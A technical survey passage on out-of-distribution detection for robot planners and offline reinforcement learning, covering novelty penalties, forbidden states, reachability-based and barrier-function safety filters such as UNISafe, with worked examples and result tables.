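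Several of these assumptions fail in a maze. The horseshoe maze is not convex, since a straight line between its two corridors crosses the wall, and there is no gap between corridor and wall. If the robot drives right up to the wall, the density of the data also drops abruptly there. The assumptions about how unfamiliar states are spread fit better, as long as the robot enters the walls at random places. But a planner that searches for low predicted costs may repeatedly choose plans that exploit the same few errors in the world model. The unfamiliar states then cluster at a few points, and these assumptions fail too.

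## How does a planner avoid the states that are flagged?

Once a threshold is set for flagging OOD states, the planner can avoid them by adding the OOD score as a penalty when it evaluates each plan, treating flagged states as forbidden, or discarding impossible subgoals before it plans a route through them. Each method has to make the planner cautious enough to stop exploiting the world model's errors without making it reject good plans.

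### Adding novelty to the cost

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias add the score to the cost. Their method, WM-VAE, combines a world model built like DINO-WM with a variational autoencoder trained on the latent states of the same images. The planner is still CEM, but it adds a penalty to the usual cost, which is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. The penalty is the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, summed over every predicted state and multiplied by a weight *w*.

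Because every predicted state counts, a plan pays for crossing an unfamiliar region even if it ends in a familiar one.

Jing and Boularias tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a pile of particles, pushes a rope, or picks up and places a cloth. They collected training data using random actions and kept the datasets small so that the world model would be imperfect. The cloth model had 100 recordings of five frames each. The error is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the scene's particles end up from their nearest counterparts in the goal arrangement. The table shows the average error over five scenes per task. A weight of 0 means no novelty term.

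| Task | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.125 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.375 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the error fell by 7% on the particles, 27% on the rope and 42% on the cloth. Eleven of the twelve results with a penalty beat the result without one, so the penalty probably helps. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because these percentages use whichever of four weights did best on the test scenes, and there were only five scenes. On the cloth, the error falls, rises and falls again as the weight grows, which looks more like noise than an effect of the weight. Jing and Boularias suspect that a large novelty term outweighs the goal, and that the best weight depends on the world model.

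On the particles and the rope, the encoder mattered at least as much as the penalty. With ResNet, an older image network, the penalised planner had an error of 0.660 on the particles and 1.403 on the rope, both higher than the unpenalised planner's errors with the newer encoder. On the cloth, the penalty mattered more. Switching to ResNet raised the error from 5.372 to 7.393, while removing the penalty raised it to 9.228.

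### When is a penalty large enough?

To work out when a penalty protects the planner, again let *P*(*u*) be the predicted cost of a plan *u* and *T*(*u*) its true cost, and let *N*(*u*) be its novelty. The planner now chooses the plan *c* with the lowest penalised cost, *P* + *wN*.

Suppose the penalty is at least as large as the model's underestimate for every candidate, so *wN*(*u*) ≥ *T*(*u*) − *P*(*u*). Then for any plan *u*,

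*T*(*c*) ≤ *P*(*c*) + *wN*(*c*) ≤ *P*(*u*) + *wN*(*u*)

The first step applies the assumption to *c*, and the second holds because the planner chose *c* over *u*. So the true cost of the chosen plan is never higher than the lowest penalised cost among the candidates.

If the penalty also covers the model's overestimates, then *P*(*u*) ≤ *T*(*u*) + *wN*(*u*), and

*T*(*c*) ≤ *T*(*u*) + 2*wN*(*u*)

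Now let *u* be *b*, the plan with the lowest true cost. The true cost of the planner's choice exceeds that of *b* by at most 2*wN*(*b*), twice the penalty on *b*. Without a penalty, the limit was 2*g*, where *g* is the largest error among all candidates. The new limit stays small even if thousands of predictions are badly wrong, as long as each carries a large enough penalty and *b* carries a small one.

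Three plans with novelties of 0, 0.5 and 8 show the effect of the weight. In this example, each plan's novelty equals the model's error for that plan.

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Novelty | Penalised, *w* = 0.25 | Penalised, *w* = 1 | Penalised, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.125 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Planner's choice | | | | C | B | A |

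A weight of 0.25 is too small, and the planner still wrongly chooses C. With a weight of 1, it chooses B, the best plan. A weight of 3 is too large, so the planner rejects B for its slight novelty and chooses A.

The planner would choose B at any weight between 0.4 and 2, but the guarantee holds only from 1, where the penalties cover the underestimates for both B and C. It still holds at 3, because A's true cost of 5 is no higher than the lowest penalised cost. A sound penalty can therefore be far too cautious, though in this example too much caution adds only 0.5 to the true cost, compared with 4.5 for too little.

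Changing the weight can't fix a detector that ranks plans wrongly. If C had a novelty of 0.3 instead of 8, no weight would make the planner choose B, because B's penalty would always be larger than C's. The planner would choose C at low weights and A at weights above 13.3.

The guarantee doesn't apply to WM-VAE as it stands, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error has no fixed relation to the world model's cost error. Jing and Boularias choose the weight by trial and error.

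### Forbidden states and penalised rewards

Two groups developed these ideas at the same time in 2020. Both trained a policy inside a learned model instead of searching for a plan at every step, but the policy can exploit the model's errors just as a planner can.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) forbid unfamiliar regions. They train an ensemble of four models and label a state-action pair as unknown if any two models disagree by more than a threshold. In the modified model, an unknown pair leads to an artificial state named HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ equals *R*, the largest reward available per step, HALT is as bad as the worst possible outcome in the real task.

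This gives a guarantee in terms of three quantities:

- *R* limits the reward per step, which lies between −*R* and *R*.
- γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less.
- α is the model's largest error on the known pairs, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event.

If the distribution of starting states is known, the policy's total reward in the modified model exceeds its real total by at most 2γ*R*α/(1 − γ)². With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, totals lie between −100 and 100. An error of α = 0.001 then allows an overestimate of about 20, and α = 0.01 allows one of 198, almost the whole range. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate on the pairs counted as known.

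Even if the model is perfect on known pairs, forbidding the unknown region can make the learned policy fall short of the best one by up to 2*R*γᵗ/(1 − γ), where *t* is the step at which the best policy first enters that region. With the same numbers, this is 181 if it enters at step 10 but only 1.3 if it enters at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no other offline method can do much better in the worst case, since the recordings contain no information about the unknown region.

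In experiments with simulated walking robots, training without HALT often went well at first, but performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance improved almost steadily, and the modified model's predicted reward never rose far above the real reward.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

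Here *u* estimates the model's error after action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight. The agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which HALT would prevent.

The guarantee has the same form as the one for plans. If *u* is never smaller than the model's error, the learned policy earns at least what any other policy earns minus twice that other policy's total penalty. But the weight that the theory requires can be very large. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, it can reach 99, so a model error of 0.1 would subtract 9.9 from a step's reward, which is at most 1.

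In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and set *u* to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this choice of *u* has no theoretical guarantee. The standard deviation also reflects randomness in the environment, so it can penalise a transition that is familiar but unpredictable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as a response to missing data, to randomness, or to both.

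The penalty improved results in one task and worsened them in another. In the first, the recordings showed a simulated two-legged robot running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 under that reward. The policy trained with the penalty averaged 4,017, so it gained by going beyond the recorded behaviour. The policy trained without the penalty averaged 2,971. In the second task, half the recordings came from an expert at controlling a hopping robot. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level, plain imitation scored 112, training without the penalty scored 56, and training with it scored only 24.

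*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes the same weakness, noting that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) attributes part of the problem to inaccurate uncertainty estimates. It argues that a penalty on single steps does not account for how model uncertainty affects the total reward over a long run. It therefore treats the model itself as uncertain while optimising the policy.

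Both methods are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents the penalised reward as a general remedy, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses it to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a predicted rollout as soon as it enters a flagged region, which is equivalent to HALT with a reward of zero. That reward deters the agent only if it could have earned more by continuing. In a maze where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal, ending the rollout early would be as attractive as reaching the goal.

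### Subgoals that cannot be reached

Planners that divide a task into subgoals often use a generator, a network that proposes future states to aim for. Some of these states may be impossible. ProQ uses a barrier to keep its keypoints out of walls, but many planners have no such check. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that most agents "blindly trust the targets they hallucinate".

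In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) add an evaluator that checks each target the generator proposes. They built a gridworld in which the agent must avoid lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then reach a monster. The agent can't drop an item, so some states become unreachable during the task.

| Target | Example | Would an OOD classifier reject it? |
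|---|---|---|
| Reachable from here | A free cell a few steps away | Probably not |
| Impossible from anywhere | A grid with no agent in it | Probably |
| Possible, but not from here | The agent without a sword, after it has picked up the sword | Probably not, because the training data contain such states |

The last row shows why familiarity isn't enough. Whether the agent can reach a target depends on where it is now, so the evaluator takes both the current state *s* and the target *g* as inputs. It estimates *D*(*s*, *g*), the number of steps the agent will need, with the update

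*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*)

where *s*′ is the next state. If *s*′ meets the target, *D*(*s*′, *g*) is 0. If the episode ends in *s*′ without meeting the target, it is infinite.

For a target two steps away, the state just before it gets the value 1 + 0 = 1, and the state before that gets 1 + 1 = 2. If the target is impossible, the count never reaches the zero that would stop it, so the updates keep raising the estimate. The method only needs a test of whether a state meets a target, not labels for which targets are possible.

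The network outputs a probability for each of 16 step counts, the last of which covers everything longer. The planner can therefore also compute the probability of reaching the target within, say, five steps. But a target 20 steps away is hard to tell from an unreachable one, because both belong in the last group.

The choice of training pairs matters as much for the evaluator as for an OOD classifier. The usual method pairs each state with another state from the same episode. An evaluator trained this way rarely or never sees an impossible target, so its estimate for one could be arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues take half of the pairs from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's proposals.

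Those proposals act as negatives, with two advantages. They are the targets that the planner will have to evaluate, and a reachable proposal does no harm because the update gives it the right distance. ProQ treats its blended states as negatives even when they land in a corridor.

In the gridworld, about 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible from anywhere and about 5% were impossible from the agent's current state. If 8% of proposals are impossible, a random chain of five subgoals has a 34% chance of containing at least one impossible subgoal. Searching for the shortest chain raises this risk, because an impossible state can look like a shortcut.

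Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator with two planners. Skipper builds a graph of subgoals, so it can often work around a bad one. LEAP uses the cross-entropy method to find a single chain of subgoals, so one bad subgoal ruins the plan. LEAP failed so often on the 12 by 12 grid that they analyzed it on an 8 by 8 grid instead. After training on a limited set of layouts, both planners chose impossible subgoals less often with the evaluator and succeeded more often in new layouts.

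Skipper benefited most when the extra training pairs came from other episodes, and LEAP when they came from the generator. In all these tests, the agent kept interacting with the environment while the evaluator learned. With a fixed dataset, the evaluator would have no new experience to correct its mistakes.

### When the goal itself is unfamiliar

Avoiding unfamiliar states makes sense only if the planner can reach its goal without entering them. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which the goal was missing from the data. The agent moved through a four-room gridworld, and every episode ended when it touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started there.

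The encoder didn't learn to represent the agent standing on the goal. The agent's position, as decoded from the latent state, was off by 10.5 cells at the goal and about 0.005 cells everywhere else. The planner never succeeded, although the model's predictions were accurate on all the usual measures. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, success rose from 0% to 100% in both versions of the model and every training run, while the usual measures stayed the same.

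A novelty penalty would not have helped, and it can cause a similar failure even when the encoder works. Suppose the data cover positions from 0 to 10 on a line and the goal is at 12. The goal cost of ending at position *x* is (12 − *x*)², and beyond 10 the novelty is (*x* − 10)². Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the position where the planner will stop:

*x* = (12 + 10*w*)/(1 + *w*)

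The agent stops at the goal, 12, when the weight *w* is 0, at 11 when *w* = 1, and at 10.5 when *w* = 3. Any positive weight makes it stop short of the goal, even if the world model is accurate there.

As a precaution, the developer can compute the goal's OOD score before planning. If the score is high, the developer can collect data near the goal, as Li, Fei and colleagues did, or choose another goal. This check can fail, because an encoder that represents the goal as a place 10.5 cells away may give it a latent state that resembles the training data.

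Common tests of these planners don't reveal the problem, because they draw their goals from the recordings. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this about its own evaluation, which follows the procedure used for LeWorldModel. Its results therefore don't cover goals outside the recordings.

### Is every unfamiliar state worth avoiding?

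Suppose a robot's recordings contain only slow driving. Driving a little faster is unfamiliar, but it may take the robot safely to a familiar place sooner. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that a uniform penalty on unfamiliar actions suppresses useful ones like this along with the dangerous ones. They designed their method, DOSER, to distinguish between the two.

DOSER detects unfamiliar inputs with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. It adds noise to an action or a state, lets the network restore it in one step, and uses the remaining error as the OOD score. One diffusion model covers the actions taken in each state, and another covers the states themselves. For each unfamiliar action, a learned model predicts the next state. DOSER treats the action as beneficial if this state passes two tests:

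- It is familiar.
- Its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action would lead to.

Beneficial actions receive a bonus equal to the difference in value between the two predicted states. Training pushes the value of all other unfamiliar actions towards the lowest possible value.

Wang and colleagues compared three versions on nine datasets of simulated robots. On average, a uniform penalty on unfamiliar actions scored 91.6, a penalty on only the harmful ones scored 92.1, and the full method, which also gives beneficial ones a bonus, scored 93.2. The full method had the highest average on eight of the nine datasets, but its advantage over the uniform penalty ranged from 0.1 to 4.2 points, with four training runs per dataset. Exempting beneficial actions from the penalty without giving them a bonus lowered the score on three datasets. These results therefore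 support the objection, but only modestly.

DOSER also relies on the learned model where that model is least reliable, because it needs a prediction of an unfamiliar action's outcome to decide whether the action is beneficial. If the model wrongly predicted that the action led to a familiar and valuable state, DOSER would reward it. Plan C in the example also looked good because the model was wrong about it. Wang and colleagues name the dependence on an accurate model as a limitation.

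The right amount of caution also depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, they found that datasets with a narrow range of behaviour needed a high weight and more varied datasets a low one. This fits the earlier bound. With varied data, an unfamiliar action is more likely to lie between recorded ones, where the model may still predict well, and a large penalty then does more harm than good.

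You, Tao and colleagues question whether a penalty addresses the main cause of failure. In TwoRoom, the straight-line latent distance that LeWorldModel's planner minimises is reliable only close to the goal. Some places far from the goal have a smaller latent distance to it than their surroundings do, and the agent gets trapped there.

Their alternative links recorded latent states to their nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path through this graph. The new cost also includes a novelty penalty, which grows when a predicted state lies far from all recorded ones. To separate the two effects, they tested a version that keeps the penalty but goes back to straight-line distances between recorded states. The table shows success rates for the most distant goals.

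| Task | Straight-line distance | With novelty penalty | With penalty and graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 41% | 95% |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Cube (robot arm) | 35% | 33% | 51% |
| PushT | 13% | 10% | 28% |

The penalty lowered the success rate in eight of the 12 combinations of task and goal distance, and its effect ranged from −5 to +14 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from the graph distance. This penalty applies only to the last predicted state and has no adjustable weight, so a penalty on every state, as in WM-VAE, might do better.

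The researchers then replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. With straight-line distances, the success rate on the most distant TwoRoom goals was still only 19%. In the guarantee for penalised plans, the true cost is the planner's own cost function applied to the real outcome. If that function scores a dead end as close to the goal, the planner can still choose it, even with a sound penalty.

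On PushT, the world model's errors did lower success. For goals 50 steps away, replacing its predictions with exact ones raised success with the straight-line cost from 43% to 58%. A good enough penalty might have recovered part of that gain by steering the planner away from wrong predictions. The penalty tested lowered success by about 3 percentage points, though the uncertainty range includes no change.

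## Is it enough to check one step at a time?

An OOD detector scores one state or transition at a time, but an agent's ability to stay within its data also depends on where it can go from there. A state may be familiar even though every sequence of actions from it leads out of the data. A planner that checks only the next step will accept a move into such a state and detect the problem only after leaving the data has become unavoidable.

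### A car that cannot turn in time

Seo and colleagues test their safety filter, UNISafe, on a simulated car that always drives at 1 m/s and turns at most 1.25 radians (about 72 degrees) per second. Its tightest circle therefore has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. In one version of the task, the car must stay within 0.6 m of a centre line, and no recorded car left this strip.

Suppose the car is on the centre line, heading straight for one edge. Even if it turns as sharply as it can, it needs 0.8 m to become parallel to the edge, and it has only 0.6 m. It will cross the edge after about 0.7 seconds and end up 0.2 m outside. Its position and heading may still be familiar, for example because some recordings stopped while a car was driving towards the edge.

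The car chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. It will still be 0.55 m from the edge after the next step, so a one-step check raises no alarm. Even after ten steps, it will be about 0.13 m inside. The planner has to predict 14 steps ahead to detect the crossing.

To avoid the edge, the car needs 0.8(1 − cos θ) metres of room, where θ is the angle between its heading and the edge. That is 0.11 m at 30 degrees, 0.4 m at 60 degrees and 0.8 m head-on. On the centre line, the car can no longer avoid the edge if θ exceeds about 76 degrees.

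### The safety Bellman equation

A branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes such points of no return for many kinds of system. It starts from a margin function ℓ(*s*), which is negative in the states to avoid. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest edge of the strip, made negative outside it. The safety value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the agent will have from state *s* onward if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. Failure is inevitable from any state where *V* is negative, and *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the set of these states the "backward reachable set". The car on the centre line has a margin of 0.6 but a safety value of −0.2.

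If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*, the safety value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max_a *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

The value of a state is its own margin or the best value available at the next step, whichever is lower. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good ending can make up for a bad step. Taking the lower value prevents this, because a single step with a negative margin makes the value of the whole trajectory negative.

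We can solve the equation by starting with *V* = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each pass extends the lookahead by one step. For the car heading towards the edge, the value falls from 0.6 to about 0.13 after ten passes, drops below zero after 14 and settles near −0.2 after about 25.

This is practical on a grid for a car with three state variables, but not for latent states with hundreds of numbers. There, a network learns *V* by reinforcement learning, using a version of the equation with a discount factor γ just below 1:

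*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ℓ(*s*), max_a *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. Training also produces a safety policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

### Lyapunov density models

The margin function above requires someone to specify where the edge is. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses the density of the training data instead. The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay close to a resting point.

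Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the density of the recorded state-action pairs. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function *G*(*s*, *a*) that meets two conditions:

- *G*(*s*, *a*) is at least −log *P*(*s*, *a*), the ordinary OOD score.
- In the next state *s*′, some action *a*′ has a value *G*(*s*′, *a*′) no higher than *G*(*s*, *a*).

These conditions guarantee that an agent can keep the data density at or above *c* forever if it starts with an action where *G*(*s*, *a*) ≤ −log *c*. The first condition ensures that the density at (*s*, *a*) is at least *c*. The second ensures that the next state has an action whose *G* is also at most −log *c*, so the same argument applies at every later step.

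Many functions meet both conditions. The least restrictive one is the highest OOD score along the best possible future, and repeating this update computes it:

*G*(*s*, *a*) ← max{−log *P*(*s*, *a*), min_a′ *G*(*s*′, *a*′)}

This is the safety Bellman equation with the signs reversed and with log *P* as the margin.

Checking the ordinary density over a longer plan does not always give a planner the same result. Kang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every planning horizon. In the nine-step version, an agent starts at 0 on a number line and earns a point for each step to the right. The recorded agents only ever moved away from 0, either left to −9 or right to 9, and each of these moves had a probability of 0.05. At −9 they always stood still, also with a probability of 0.05. At 9 they took 100 different actions, each with a probability of 0.0005.

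A planner that requires a probability of at least 0.05 for each of the next nine actions moves right, since all nine moves are in the data. After one step it is trapped, because no recorded agent moved left from 1, and continuing right leads to 9, where no action has a probability of at least 0.05. The planner fails even with the exact dynamics and probabilities. A horizon of ten steps would solve this case but fail on a line one step longer. *G*, by contrast, is 7.6 for the first step right and 3.0 for the first step left, so a limit of 3.0 sends the agent left, where it can stand still indefinitely.

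How much of the data an agent can stay within also depends on how people collected it. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals outwards unless a controller steadies it. When the data contains random actions, the agent can stay in high-density states only very close to the centre. When the data comes from a controller that steadies the system, the agent can stay in most of the high-density region, because the data includes the actions needed to do so.

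The experiments used a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin. The planner sampled between 1,024 and 8,000 random actions and used its world model to predict only one step ahead, relying on *G* to account for later steps. In all three tasks, it earned more reward with a limit on *G* than with a limit on density or ensemble disagreement, or with no limit. The hopping robot fell over with a loose limit, reached its goal with a moderate one and stood still with a strict one.

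For the robot and the lander, however, Kang and colleagues assigned very low densities by hand to states where an episode ended early, such as after a fall. *G* therefore had information about failures that an ordinary density model doesn't have, which may account for part of its advantage. They also used the failure rate to judge how often the agent left the data, rather than measuring it directly.

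A learned *G* also has a weaker guarantee than an exact one. With a discount factor γ, the guaranteed log density after *t* steps is at best γ⁻ᵗ log *c*, before accounting for learning errors. The insulin task used γ = 0.9, so if *c* is 0.05, the guaranteed density after 20 steps is only 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The other two tasks used no discount.

### Barriers that correct an action gradually

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build a filter that changes a proposed action only as much as necessary. It uses a barrier function *B*(*s*), which is positive inside the region where the agent should stay and negative outside. In every state of that region, some action must satisfy a condition on how fast *B* changes. In a simple form, with a constant *k*, it is

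d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*kB*

Suppose *B* is a robot's distance from a wall and *k* = 2. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m away, but at no more than 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m away, so it never reaches the wall.

One barrier that works for a car heading towards an edge is the room left after its sharpest turn, *B* = *d* − 0.8(1 − cos θ), where *d* is the distance to that edge. Distance alone would not work because the car can't slow down. *B* stays constant while the car turns away as sharply as it can. For the car on the centre line facing the edge, *B* = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the same as its safety value.

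Castañeda and colleagues learn *B* in the latent space of camera images, using only recordings of safe behaviour. Training pushes *B* above zero on recorded states and below zero on negatives, and enforces the condition on *B*'s rate of change for the recorded actions. A second network learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. To make the negatives, the method draws random actions, keeps those the network rates as unlikely, and predicts the state each would lead to after one step.

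These negatives lie close to the data, where the classifier's boundary has to be. The method also avoids the double exposures produced by blending two images. But an unusual action can still lead to an ordinary state, so some negatives may fall inside the data, as ProQ's blends do.

At each step, the filter finds the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition. The dynamics model is linear in the action, so this is a standard optimisation problem, and the whole calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds.

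In one test, a round robot headed straight for goals in a room with a square obstacle. In the other, a car drove along a corridor with four corners under a controller that never steered. The table shows the share of time spent in collision and the total size of the filter's corrections. For the two rival filters, it shows results at whichever of three thresholds gave the fewest collisions.

| Filter | Room: collisions | Room: corrections | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: corrections |
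|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density of the action | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble variance | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function prevented more collisions than the action density and needed smaller corrections. Part of its advantage over both other methods may come from how those methods handled emergencies. They tried 200 random actions and, if none passed, executed the original action. Each test consisted of 20 simulations.

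The learned barrier doesn't guarantee that the agent stays in the region the data covers, because training enforces the conditions only at a finite number of points. Training also requires recordings without doomed states. If a recording stops while a car is driving towards the edge and can no longer turn in time, training pushes *B* above zero for states that the filter should prevent.

### Treating an unreliable prediction as a failure

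UNISafe also learns from recorded failures, if there are any. It builds on LatentSafe, an earlier filter that trains a classifier to recognise known failures in latent space and then learns the safety value from the world model's predictions.

LatentSafe is vulnerable where the world model has no data. Seo and colleagues show a predicted sequence in which the car drives into an obstacle, which no car does in the recorded data. In the next predicted image, the car has jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the approach to the obstacle as safe, and a detector that checks only the predicted state will classify that state as in-distribution.

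UNISafe therefore adds a number *u* to the latent state *z*, which measures the uncertainty of the transition that led there. The margin becomes

ℓ̃(*z*, *u*) = min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}

Here ε is the OOD threshold, calibrated on whole familiar trajectories, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε.

The jump to a safe place has a high *u*, so the margin is negative at that step even though the predicted state looks harmless. The safety Bellman equation keeps the lowest margin, so the value is also negative in every earlier state from which the car can't avoid such a step.

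During operation, the filter follows these rules:

1. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action.
2. If its safety value is above a small limit δ, execute the proposed action.
3. Otherwise, execute the safety policy's action.

An additional rule stops the robot if even the safety policy's action has an uncertainty above ε.

### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of five or ten small networks, trained after the world model is finished. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread. The score measures how much the networks disagree, using the same difference of entropies as in the example of the door that may or may not open. UNISafe uses a variant of entropy called quadratic Rényi entropy, −log ∫*p*², because it has an exact formula for mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

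Suppose two networks predict a single number, with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ. The score is then

*u* = −log[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2]

If the two networks' predicted means differ by 4 and σ = 1, the score is 0.67, close to its maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69. With the same difference and σ = 10, the score is 0.02, because both networks predict so much randomness that their distributions mostly overlap. The variance of the means is the same in both cases.

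Seo and colleagues use small separate networks rather than several complete world models because a world model learns its latent states and its predictions together. An ensemble of world models would therefore have to predict states that keep changing during training. The small networks also need less computation, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

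### Results for the car

In the strip task, the training data were 1,000 trajectories that never crossed an edge, so the filter had to infer the danger from missing data alone. The simulator's exact safety value shows which states are safe. The last column gives the share of test runs that stayed inside the strip.

| OOD score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
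| Density of the latent state | 99% | 56% | 64% |
| Density of state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Largest predicted variance | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Variance of the means | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| UNISafe, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% | – |
| UNISafe, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% | – |

The density of the latent state alone missed 44% of the unsafe states. The paper's appendix instead describes these errors as false alarms on safe states, but raising the threshold, which makes a detector flag less, lowers the rate in the third column, so that column must measure the unsafe states the filter catches. This reading also fits the jumps in the world model's predictions, because a density over predicted states can't flag an impossible step that ends in a familiar state. Including the action helps because the action that caused the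 jump is unusual.

UNISafe's results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 mainly caused more false alarms. A change of 0.3 is large on this scale, because the score can't exceed log 10 ≈ 2.3 if all ten networks predict the same spread.

In a second version of the task, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included 50 random trajectories, in some of which the car hit it. UNISafe wrongly rated 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for LatentSafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of runs and LatentSafe in 63%. Across all roughly 10,000 starting positions, LatentSafe kept the car safe in 98% of runs and UNISafe in 97%.

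UNISafe's advantage shrinks as the data cover more failures. Without random trajectories, balanced accuracy (the average of the two recognition rates) was 84% for UNISafe and 50% for LatentSafe, which is no better than guessing. With 500, both reached 97%.

The obstacle task also needed an exception to the rule that unfamiliar states are unsafe. Leaving the area shown in the image was safe but unfamiliar, so a strict filter would have penalized a successful escape. Seo and colleagues waived the uncertainty penalty there by using the car's true position, which a robot with only camera images would not have.

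### Results for the robot arm

The next test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model and filter learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe. The table shows outcomes from 1,000 random starting positions. "Safe data only" is a filter that learned from successful attempts alone and treated every failure as unfamiliar.

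| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Safe data only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate from 41% to 20%. The paper says this is the lowest failure rate, but the version that uses the variance of the means failed in 18% of runs. However, that version left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded less often than the arm without any filter. Ensemble disagreement gave the best balance, although its success rate was only one percentage point above that of the filter trained on safe data. The main difference between those two is that some runs that would have failed ended unfinished instead.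 UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 14% for the filter trained on safe data.

The filter also helped when Seo and colleagues changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Failures fell from 52% to 22% with the same task policy, and from 58% to 31% with a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations. With the imitation policy, the share of unfinished runs rose from 25% to 31%.

Another experiment tested whether a penalty on uncertain transitions, like MOPO's, could replace the filter. A policy trained with such a penalty failed in 63% of runs on the original blocks. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, though a third of runs then went unfinished. The comparison used only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have prevented more failures.

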